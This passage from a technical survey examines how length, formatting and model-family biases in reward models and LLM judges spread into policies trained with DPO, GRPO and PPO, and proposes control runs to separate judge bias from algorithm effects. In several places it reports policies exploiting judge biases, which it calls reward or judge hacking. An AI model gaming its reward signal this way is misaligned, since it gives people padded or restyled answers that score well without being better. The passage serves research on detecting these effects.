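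Static measurements suggest that reward models still favor longer answers, though perhaps less strongly than in 2023. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 between reward and length for reward models trained to have no length bias. These correlations are lower than those of Singhal and colleagues, but the two studies scored different answers and used different statistics. Some of the correlation may also reflect the quality of longer answers rather than bias.

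Differences between training algorithms make the recent runs harder to compare. GRPO, for example, divides each answer's contribution to the training loss by its length in tokens, so it penalizes each token of a bad answer less when the answer is long. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, cites a finding that this kind of optimization bias artificially lengthens outputs, especially incorrect ones.

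Weng and colleagues used a different algorithm, GSPO, which tends to shorten answers, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). With GSPO, the same model's answers grew longer when it trained on a mixture of visual and mathematical problems but became much shorter when it trained on the visual problems alone. The algorithms may therefore partly explain why answers doubled in length under GRPO but grew by 11% under GSPO, so the difference does not show that one reward model favors length more than the other.

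## Length growth in direct preference optimization

Researchers can also use DPO to check the sixth premise of the optimization test, that the preference signal and not the algorithm lengthened the answers. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of labeled pairs, so they can count how often the preferred answer is the longer one and compare this with what the policy learns.

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimizes

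loss = −E log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ), where r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The policy's implicit reward, r̂, is zero for every answer at the start of training. Training raises it for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Each pair's weight in an update is σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ), which is initially 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

### From a small preference to a large change

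Park and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons. In both sets, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data, and were longer when β was smaller.

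A weak preference for longer answers in the labels can have a large effect on its own, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the algorithm lengthens answers. Suppose that people choose the longer of two answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. At the exact optimum, the odds of a long answer are exp(0.2/β) times those under the starting policy. If the starting policy writes long answers half the time, their share rises to 60% with β = 0.5, 88% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05.

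Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed this kind of amplification in *BA-DPO* with the gender of signed names instead of length. They added signatures to answers and simulated annotators who, on average, favored women's names. DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.5 to 0.96. Women's and men's names were almost the same length in tokens, so the preference in the labels must have caused the shift.

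However, the calculation does not fully explain Park and colleagues' result. It accounts for a shift toward the longer answers in the preference data, but many of the policy's answers were longer than almost any in that data.

### A length penalty inside the loss

To control the growth, Park and colleagues subtracted α for each token from the reward in the standard objective. With |y| as the number of tokens in an answer, the policy should now

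maximize E[ r(x, y) − α|y| ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The optimum has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

As in ordinary DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels, which leaves the DPO loss with one extra term:

loss = −E log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + α( |y_w| − |y_l| ) )

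The extra term reduces the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won. With α = 0.01, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the data. Some policies trained with the penalty and a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO policies with β = 0.5, but had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. These penalized policies had also moved further from the starting policy. The comparison therefore shows that DPO can improve answers without making them longer, but it doesn't show that the usual extra length is worthless.

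Comparing policies with the same β is more informative on that point. The penalty made answers much shorter, while the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries. Neither change in win rate was statistically significant. With only 256 answers per policy, the comparison could have missed a difference of a few points. But GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, so the similar win rates suggest that much of the extra length added little.

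One dialogue run supports the same conclusion. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length and reached its highest win rate. Length and KL divergence then kept rising, but the win rate improved no further. With the penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Across all the runs, length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated, so a policy can change a great deal without writing much more.

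### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward was almost unrelated to length among the labeled answers, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance among the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, exploits a reward that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

Some of this correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. A trained policy tends to choose tokens that training has made more likely, so the log ratios of its own tokens are positive on average, and their sum tends to grow with the length of the answer. Suppose that answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and that each token adds an average of 0.03 nats, independently of the others. For small changes to a policy, the variance of a token's log ratio is about twice its mean, so length would explain about a third of the variance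 in the implicit reward, even if training had given the policy no preference for length.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* repeated the regression on Reddit summaries with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger two, and more when the policy had stayed closer to its starting point. The calculation above predicts the opposite effect for a smaller KL budget, since length's share would fall from a third to about 14% if each token added only 0.01 nats. The effect of the KL budget must therefore have another cause.

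The paper hypothesizes that a policy relies on simpler features when it has little capacity or can change only a little during training. Length is a simpler feature than accuracy because writing more is a similar change on every prompt, while being more accurate requires different knowledge for each question. If this is right, much of what a small or briefly trained model learns may be to write more, even when the labels reward many other things. Researchers who test a judge by training a 1-billion-parameter policy could therefore see more length growth than the same judge would cause in a larger one.

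The policies also exploited features other than length. With Park and colleagues' penalty, the win rate still peaked and then declined as the KL divergence grew. At low KL divergence, the penalty lowered the win rate.

### Whether summing over tokens adds length

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that part of the growth comes from DPO itself. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. They argue that when the preferred answer is longer, the extra terms inflate its reward and give the pair too much influence on training. Their method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens. If one answer has 200 tokens and the other has 100, it uses only 100 randomly chosen tokens from the longer answer.

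The direction of this effect is less certain than they suggest. For example, suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and β = 0.1. If training has raised the log probability of every token by 0.05, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 0.5, and the pair's weight falls to 0.38. If training has lowered every log probability by 0.05, the difference is −0.5 and the weight rises to 0.62. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers often both fall during training, so the second case is realistic. The longer answer also contributes more terms to the gradient, whatever the pair's weight.

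*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that summing token log probabilities instead discourages long answers, because each additional token lowers the total. But DPO subtracts the starting policy's log probability, which also falls with length, so the two cancel exactly at the start of training.

At the optimum, summing over tokens favors neither long nor short answers, because two answers with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. Any lengthening due to the sum in ordinary DPO must therefore arise because training stops short of the optimum or fits it imperfectly. Averaging over tokens makes the factor depend on length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the average with β = 5 to remove the influence of length. With this loss, an implicit reward of 0.1 multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by about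 7 and that of a 200-token answer by about 55. When the reward is negative, the longer answer's probability is reduced more.

Lu and colleagues tested their explanation on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs. They selected 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. Tulu2, a 13-billion-parameter model, averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after DPO on the first subset but only 40.6 after DPO on the second. SamPO raised the average for the second subset to 49.7. The way DPO handles length clearly affected the results on these pairs, but benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how much length growth it caused.

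Their other runs, and later ones by Ferrara and colleagues, measured length directly. The table gives mean answer lengths in tokens.

| Starting model and training data | Before | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B, UltraFeedback (Lu and colleagues) | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback (Lu and colleagues) | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic dialogue (Lu and colleagues) | – | 250 | 113 |
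| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries (Lu and colleagues) | – | 54 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MultiPref (Ferrara and colleagues) | 289 | 385 | 421 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiPref (Ferrara and colleagues) | 310 | 378 | 383 |

In the Tulu2 run, SamPO removed 30% of the length growth and had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.6%, against 15.0% for DPO. On dialogue, it more than halved answer length, but it produced longer summaries than DPO did. On MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 annotators, it lengthened the smaller model's answers further and made no clear difference to the larger model's.

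In the MultiPref runs, SamPO moved the small model's policy further than DPO did, with a KL divergence per token of 0.044 compared with 0.033, so the runs are not a clean comparison of the two losses. The difference may arise because SamPO counts fewer tokens, so each token's probability has to change more to produce the same difference in reward.

The length growth from DPO also varies with the starting model. DPO on the same UltraFeedback data lengthened Tulu2's answers by 110 tokens and Llama 3's by one. Lu and colleagues attribute Llama 3's stability to its earlier training, which already included RLHF and DPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports shorter answers after DPO. On Arena-Hard, one model's answers shrank from 1,254 tokens to 921 and another's from 580 to 533, while both models' win rates rose. Other influences can therefore outweigh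 any tendency of DPO to lengthen answers.

### Removing the preference from the labels

Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, is better evidence about the labels. In MultiPref, annotators chose the longer answer 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. For such pairs, BA-DPO adds a learned constant to the reward difference if the preferred answer is longer and subtracts it if the preferred answer is shorter. The constant can account for the annotators' general preference for length, so the policy doesn't have to learn it. BA-DPO still sums over tokens, as DPO does.

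It removed between 45% and 51% of the growth in both models, with almost the same KL divergence as DPO. This suggests that the labels' general preference for longer answers caused about half of the growth. The rest could come from the algorithm, from content that tends to accompany length, or from a part of the preference that the constant did not capture.

The strength of a preference in the labels also doesn't determine how much a feature will change. The MultiPref annotators favored markdown about as strongly as length, yet DPO barely changed how often the policies used it.

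### Offline and online DPO

All of these runs used offline DPO, in which the labels are complete before training starts. Nobody compares the trained policy's own answers, so the loss does not directly control their probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example in which a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. A policy minimizes the loss as long as it keeps A and B equally likely, even if it gives nearly all the probability to C, which nobody has judged. If C were very long, the policy would become more verbose even though no label had favored length.

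In online DPO, the policy writes new pairs of answers during training, a judge labels them, and the policy learns from the labels. If the judge keeps choosing the longer answer, each round can lengthen the answers further. If it prefers moderately long answers but rejects very long ones, its labels start to favor shorter answers once the policy's answers get too long, a correction that offline DPO lacks. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that in this kind of repeated training, both a length penalty in the reward and Park and colleagues' extra term reduced length only to a limited extent.

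Lu and colleagues' iterative DPO repeats training without new judgments. It replaces the starting policy in the loss with the latest policy, so the policy can move further without being penalized for earlier changes. Tulu2's answers were longer under iterative DPO than under ordinary DPO (400 tokens compared with 372), but Llama 3's were shorter (403 compared with 422).

Online DPO is therefore the more direct test of a judge. The optimization test's first premise is that the judge's score rose, and after an offline run, researchers must have the judge score the new answers to check this.

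### Separating the judge from the algorithm

To test whether the judge causes length growth, researchers can train the same starting policy with two algorithms and the same judge. They might use one set of the judge's labels both for DPO and to train a reward model for PPO. If only DPO lengthens the answers, the labels alone do not fully explain the growth. Different algorithms produce different KL divergences for the same amount of optimization, so it is better to compare answer lengths at points where the judge gives both policies the same average score.

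The alternative is to keep the algorithm and change the labels. The simplest change is to shuffle them, by choosing at random which answer in each pair counts as preferred. With d as the difference in implicit reward, the expected loss on a pair is then

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

With shuffled labels, the expected loss is smallest at d = 0, where training starts, so the labels don't train the policy to write longer answers. If answers still grow consistently across several shuffles, the cause is in the training procedure. A run without growth is less informative, because the policy may hardly change, and the imbalance that Lu and colleagues describe appears only after the log ratios have moved away from zero.

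Length-balanced labels avoid this problem because they still teach the policy something. Researchers can balance labels by removing pairs, as Singhal and colleagues did for reward models, and some data are already close to balanced. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) pairs answers from two models and labels one model's answers as preferred. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of pairs from two Qwen models, but in 44% to 48% of pairs from OLMo 2 models. If DPO lengthens answers even when the labels are balanced, the algorithm may be the cause, or the labels may favor a quality that takes more words to achieve.

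An algorithm may also affect the length of some answers more than others. GRPO's division by length, for example, should lengthen wrong answers more than right ones. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while right answers stayed at 212. With only 100 problems, a difference this small could be due to chance.

Even if the labels cause all the growth, the judge may not be biased. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from preference labels whether a feature improves answers or every annotator overvalues it by the same amount. Adding a constant to the true reward of long answers and subtracting it from every annotator's bias toward them leaves the probability of each label unchanged. A judge that labels all the pairs is the only annotator, so its labels cannot show how much of its preference for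 length is justified.

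## Formatting and the style of the judge's model family

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because researchers can remove the bold type from an answer without changing its words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models this way. They collected seven language models' answers to real users' prompts and removed one pattern at a time, such as bold text, lists, emojis or links, to produce 200 pairs of answers for each pattern.

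With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, bold text had a win rate of 89.5%, counting a tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of the pairs, called 19% ties and chose the plain version in 1%. The reported win rate for lists is 75.75%, although the paper's count of wins and ties gives 71%. Emojis and links both won more than 86% of the time. The open models had different preferences. ArmoRM, for example, favored bold text in 98% of pairs, was neutral about lists (50.5%) and chose the version with a link only 27% of the time.

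Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate, which assumes that the formatting adds nothing to quality. That assumption is plausible for exclamation marks but not always for lists, and deleting a link can delete information.

They also give two examples in which formatting reversed GPT-4's verdict. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were 148.51 meters, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal notation. After the researchers bolded the labels in the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. The examples show that formatting can outweigh a small difference in content, but they don't show how often this happens or whether formatting can outweigh an error.

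### From a preference to a trained policy

Zhang and colleagues then planted formatting biases in reward models and trained policies against them. They first removed answers that contained the formatting patterns, which left 71,600 preference pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list won, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time if the added pairs equaled 0.7% of the data, and 71.5% of the time if they equaled just 0.14%, or about 100 pairs.

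The small percentages make these results look more surprising than they are. The researchers had already removed the other answers with lists, so the reward model's only evidence about lists came from the added pairs, and the answer with a list won in all of them. A hundred such pairs would probably have much less effect in ordinary data, where lists sometimes lose.

Under best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, formatting became more common as n grew. With a reward model biased toward bold text and lists, the share of selected answers containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Lists also became more common with the reward model with no planted bias, although it had barely preferred them in the paired comparison. It may have preferred something that often comes with lists, such as bold text or fuller content. DPO on Llama's answers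 also increased both bold text and lists with every reward model.

For a longer comparison, they trained a starting policy that used little formatting against a reward model with both biases. Iterative DPO sampled and labeled new answers in three rounds, while offline DPO used all the prompts at once. The table gives the share of answers with each pattern and the scores on four benchmarks, all in percent. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

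| Policy | Bold | Lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 | 28.8 |

Both methods that sampled new answers during training produced more formatting than offline DPO, especially bold text. After one round of training on a third of the prompts, iterative DPO already produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did after training on all of them. The later increase therefore came from scoring the policy's new answers.

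Under iterative DPO, bold text rose by 27 percentage points and lists by 29. But the odds, which the formula for the optimal policy multiplies, rose about 99-fold for bold text and only 3.4-fold for lists. In paired comparisons, the reward model had scored the formatted version higher at nearly the same rate for both patterns, 83% for bold text and 80% for lists. A win rate doesn't measure how much higher the formatted version scores, so it is a poor guide to how much more common training will make a feature.

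These runs are not a full optimization test, because none of the benchmarks is a suitable gold measure. Scores on mathematics and programming changed by less than four points in either direction, but those tasks are a poor measure of how well a model answers open-ended prompts. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, which does use open-ended prompts, roughly doubled or tripled. However, its judge is GPT-4, which strongly favors bold text, and its adjustment corrects for length but not formatting. The experiment therefore shows that a known bias can make formatting more common in a policy's answers, but not whether those answers improved.

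Planting a bias may not be necessary. Another group had trained the same starting policy with iterative DPO and a reward model built on more preference data. The resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table.

The evidence for more recent judges is mostly about length. *RLAR* (2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards. It also describes a formatting failure with three reward models. The instructions for GSM8K asked for a row of hash signs before the final answer, while the instructions for another set of math problems asked for the answer in a box. The trained policies put every answer in a box and scored zero on GSM8K.

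*RLAR* treats this as reward hacking, but the policies may have carried one set's format over to the other because the reward models did not penalize it. In either case, the policies may still have been able to do arithmetic despite scoring zero. When formatting is the suspected bias, the gold measure has to accept a correct answer in any format, or a change in formatting will look like a loss of quality.

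### Self-preference and family preference

Model families differ in how they format answers, so a judge's preference for bold text can look like a preference for a model family. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with a Llama-based reward model, then ranked them again after correcting it for bold text and lists. All four Llama-based models fell in the ranking, and the four systems based on Claude or GPT-4 rose.

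Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality deserves. Family preference is the same tendency toward answers from related models, such as other sizes or versions from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates family preference by never letting a judge score its own answers. To show either bias, researchers have to rule out that the favored answers are simply better. Strong models tend to be good at both judging and writing, so an unbiased judge may often choose its own answers.

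Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations with gold judgments. They take a judge's win rate for its own answers against another model's, then subtract the win rate that a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gives the same answers. If δ is the true difference in quality between two answers and b is the judge's bias toward its own, the result estimates

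E[ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

This is zero when b is zero, however good the judge's answers are.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each judged their own answers against the other's. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time when Qwen was the judge, 50.0% when Llama was, and 54.5% when the panel was. Measured against the panel, Qwen undervalued its own answers by 2.2 percentage points and Llama overvalued its own by 4.5. Without the panel's result, Qwen would have seemed to favor itself, because it rated its own answers higher than Llama did.

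The two judges' scores add up to 2.3 points, the difference between the win rates they gave Qwen. Changing the panel would change how much of this sum counts as each judge's bias, but not the sum itself. For example, when Chen and colleagues dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for a later experiment, the scores of the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B changed from 21.6% and 0.4% to 18.7% and 3.3%, and the sum stayed at 22.0. To check the full panel, people compared 100 pairs of answers. They agreed with the panel on 74% of them, while about 54% agreement would be expected by chance.

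A high score can also come from poor judging. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7% when paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Suppose the panel gave such a small model's answers a win rate of 5%. A judge that chose at random would give them 50%, for a score of 45% with no self-preference. Chen and colleagues find that larger models have less self-preference, but some of the difference may be due to better judgment.

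Style seems to explain part of the effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both Llama models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the smaller model's score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. A comparison of text embeddings suggested the content had changed little. But DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model and may have improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them, and a smaller gap in quality would also lower the score of a judge that was partly guessing.

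Other studies find family preferences that are usually modest. In *GAUGE* (2026), an Opus 4.8 judge rated AI agents higher than a GPT-5.5 judge did, and the gap was 0.75 points (out of 7) larger for Claude agents than for others. Without a gold measure, the larger gap could mean that Opus favored Claude agents or that GPT-5.5 undervalued them. *CAREBench* (2026) analyzed 7,489 verdicts on child safety, controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's overall performance, and found that judges were slightly more lenient toward their own family. In *CoEval* (2026), excluding judges from the same family changed no model's score by more than 0.016. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family preference in GPT and Claude judges, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than expected.

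These comparisons between models do not predict what happens in training. A judge may give every answer by a Qwen model an extra point, but if the policy is a Qwen model, all its answers get the same bonus and the optimal policy does not change. The judge can shift the policy toward a family's style only if the policy's own answers vary in how close they are to that style and the judge scores the closer ones higher. Even a slight preference could then produce a strong signal under GRPO.

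### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor models trained on its own output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models compare the students.

If a student's win rate is a when its own teacher is the judge and b when the other teacher is, then the preference leakage score for that student is

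(a − b) / (a + b)

and the researchers average this over the two students. With two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins 61.8% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38.2% of those judged by the other's.

That was the score for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Li and colleagues place in the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are from other series in the same families. Judges more closely related to the teachers therefore favored the students more. But the last two judges are also older and probably less accurate. Random errors push both win rates toward 50%, which lowers the score even if the preference is just as strong.

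The effect also depended on the pair of teachers. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was −0.1% with Mistral-7B and 1.7% with Qwen-2.5-14B, so these teachers hardly favored their own students. The leakage score measures how much two judges disagree, not which one is right, and the same is true of the sum of two judges' self-preference scores.

Formatting accounts for some of the leakage. In a later experiment, a Qwen model rewrote the students' answers to neutralize one kind of feature at a time. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralizing style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, neutralizing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and neutralizing wording lowered it to 11.2%. These reductions total 22.5 points, more than the original score, so the three kinds of feature overlap, and the preference for a family's style is partly a preference for formatting.

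Most of this is only indirect evidence about training against a judge, because the students imitated a teacher's text and never received a judge's score. In a closer test, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on human-written answers, then used DPO to train one copy on GPT-4o's preferences and another on Gemini's. The leakage score was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the score after imitation.

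Even this result does not show that the policies began to write like their judges. A policy trained on one judge's choices should score higher with that judge than with another, even if the judges differ only in how much weight they give to completeness. DPO's lower score makes sense because its labels can only favor one available answer over another, while imitation gives the student whole answers in the teacher's style.

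### Measuring movement toward a family's style

The most direct way to measure a model family's style is to train a classifier to identify which family wrote a text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to identify which of three student models had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The judges did little better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether a text sounds familiar is not a substitute for a classifier.

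For an optimization test, researchers could train such a classifier on several families' answers to the same prompts, so that it cannot use topic to tell the families apart. They would then apply it to the policy's answers before and after training. If it assigned a higher probability to the judge's family after training, that would suggest the policy had moved toward that family's style.

A classifier may identify a model family mainly by its long answers or frequent lists. A policy that only learned to write more lists would then appear to be moving toward the family that uses them most. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing markdown and matching answer lengths before they train the classifier. The classifier also needs a "none of these" category, because training may produce text unlike any family's, which would otherwise be assigned to one of them.

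Another measure is how probable the answers are under models from different families. *Who Judges Matters* records the probability each judge assigns to an answer's tokens, then checks how much the estimated family preference changes after accounting for that probability. It cites earlier work linking self-preference to perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. If judges reward text that is predictable to them, a policy could score higher by writing what the judge's family would write.

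Training may also make the answers more predictable to every model, so the useful measure is the difference in gain between families. Suppose the average log probability per character rises from −0.50 to −0.40 under a Qwen model and from −0.52 to −0.43 under a Llama model. The gains are 0.10 and 0.09, so only 0.01 is specific to Qwen. Averaging per character avoids a distortion that arises because families split text into tokens differently. This method requires models that output the probability of a given text, which many commercial models do not.

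Researchers can also compare a model's win rate from a judge in its own family with its win rates from judges in other families. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, checked the judges this way in an experiment where small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models wrote feedback on stories. They defined a family's gap as the win rate from its own judge minus the average win rate from the others. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's win rate for a family was above or below the average of the other two judges.

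| Judge | Gemma's feedback | Llama's feedback | Qwen's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama 70B | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen 72B | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

The Llama judge seems to favor its own family by 2.63 points, but the Qwen judge favors Llama's feedback almost as much. The gap arises mainly because the Gemma judge rates that feedback lower than the others do. Qwen's gap is negative, so it rates its own family more harshly. With only three judges, one unusual judge can make another appear to favor its own family. The reinforcement learning in this study used reward models fitted to human ratings, so the table doesn't show what training against these judges would do.

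In an optimization test, researchers would calculate the gap before and after training. The same-family judge should not be the one that supplied the reward, because training is meant to raise that judge's score. A larger gap after training would still not prove that the policy's style had changed, since related judges can share errors about content. For example, a policy may learn to make false claims that all Qwen judges accept, even though it sounds no more like a Qwen model than before. The classifier can help distinguish a change in style from shared errors about content.

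### Training one policy against several families

A direct test would train copies of one policy against judges from different families and measure how far each copy moved toward each family's style. No study appears to have done this, though a few come close.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) used DPO to train two versions of a policy, one on GPT-4o's labels and the other on labels from the researchers' own 32-billion-parameter judge. The second version scored higher on AlignBench, a quality benchmark, but the scores do not show whether either version came to write like its judge.

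*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained a Qwen policy to act as a caregiver, with a much larger Qwen model as judge. The researchers considered the risk that the policy was learning Qwen's phrasing or hedging instead of better care, so they had both the Qwen judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 score the final policy and measured how well the two agreed. Agreement on the final policy alone is a weak test, because the two judges could rank its answers identically even if the Qwen judge gave every one an extra point for style. Having both judges score the starting policy too would show whether the Qwen judge's scores had risen by more than DeepSeek's.

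*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the closest design. It tests whether a judge's traits can pass to a student model through the judge's scores, using judges based on the student's own model, a different model from the same family, and a model from another family. In eight configurations where the effect was already established, the measure of transfer averaged 0.041 with the student's own model as judge, −0.007 with the same-family judge and 0.012 with the other-family judge. For these traits, the same-family judge produced no more transfer than the unrelated one. Writing style is more visible than these traits, so it might spread even where they do not.

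A direct test would also have to separate a family's style from habits that many judges reward. If copies trained against Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all began to use more lists, the classifier might label all three as more like Gemma. The effect specific to Gemma's judge is how much further the copy trained against it moves toward Gemma's style than the other two copies do.

The result also depends on the starting policy. A Gemma policy already writes like Gemma, so training has little room to strengthen that style. A policy from another family may write like Gemma so rarely that the judge has almost nothing to reward. A null result from a single starting policy would therefore be hard to interpret.

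If the copy trained against Gemma's judge moved toward Gemma's style, researchers would still need to know whether its answers had improved. Another developer's judge may also have learned the same style. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the students learned from a Mistral model that had itself learned from the judge's answers, and the leakage score was still about 20%. Developers rarely disclose which models' answers they trained on, so researchers often cannot check for such a connection.

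## Control runs and measurements that make the test informative

In a control run, researchers repeat the training with one part changed, usually the reward, and compare the results. Control runs help show whether the training recipe could have raised quality at all, and whether the judge's reward or the algorithm made the answers longer.

### The procedure

1. Choose the judge, including its exact prompt and sampling settings, and the starting policy.
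2. List the surface features to measure, and write the code that measures them.
3. Choose the gold measure. Decide how large a change in it will count as a gain, and how much drift in a feature will count as growth.
4. Train several copies of the policy against the judge, with different random seeds, for a fixed number of steps.
5. At regular intervals, have each copy answer the same held-out prompts. Record the judge's score, the gold score, every feature and the KL divergence from the starting policy, and save the answers.
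6. Repeat the training with the control rewards.
7. Plot every measurement against both training steps and KL divergence, and compare runs at equal KL divergence.

The first three steps should come before any training, because the result can depend on choices that seem minor. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of training on code, compares programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs with other tasks. The gap is 0.96 points (t = 1.07) under one rule for classifying tasks as exposed to this problem, and 2.84 points (t = 3.95) under another. A researcher who picked the rule after seeing the results could report either a clear effect or none.

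Researchers need to record the gold score separately because the judge's scores don't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what researchers observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect these answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also recommends measuring how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the policy's own answers, at both the start and end of training.

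Training steps measure how long a policy has trained, and KL divergence measures how far it has moved. An answer's KL divergence is a sum over its tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers can have a higher value even if it has changed no more at each token. KL divergence per token is therefore also worth recording when length is the suspected bias.

### The gold-reward control

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a separate study from the work of Wang and colleagues, follows much of this procedure. Wang fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, then trained them with GRPO on another 5,473 problems for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the reference answer. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No" when asked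 whether the final answer was correct.

Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The gold measure was accuracy on 200 held-out problems under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The table shows averages over seeds for some of the combinations and for the gold-reward control, which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

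| Reward | Policy | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Largest gain at any step | Share the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
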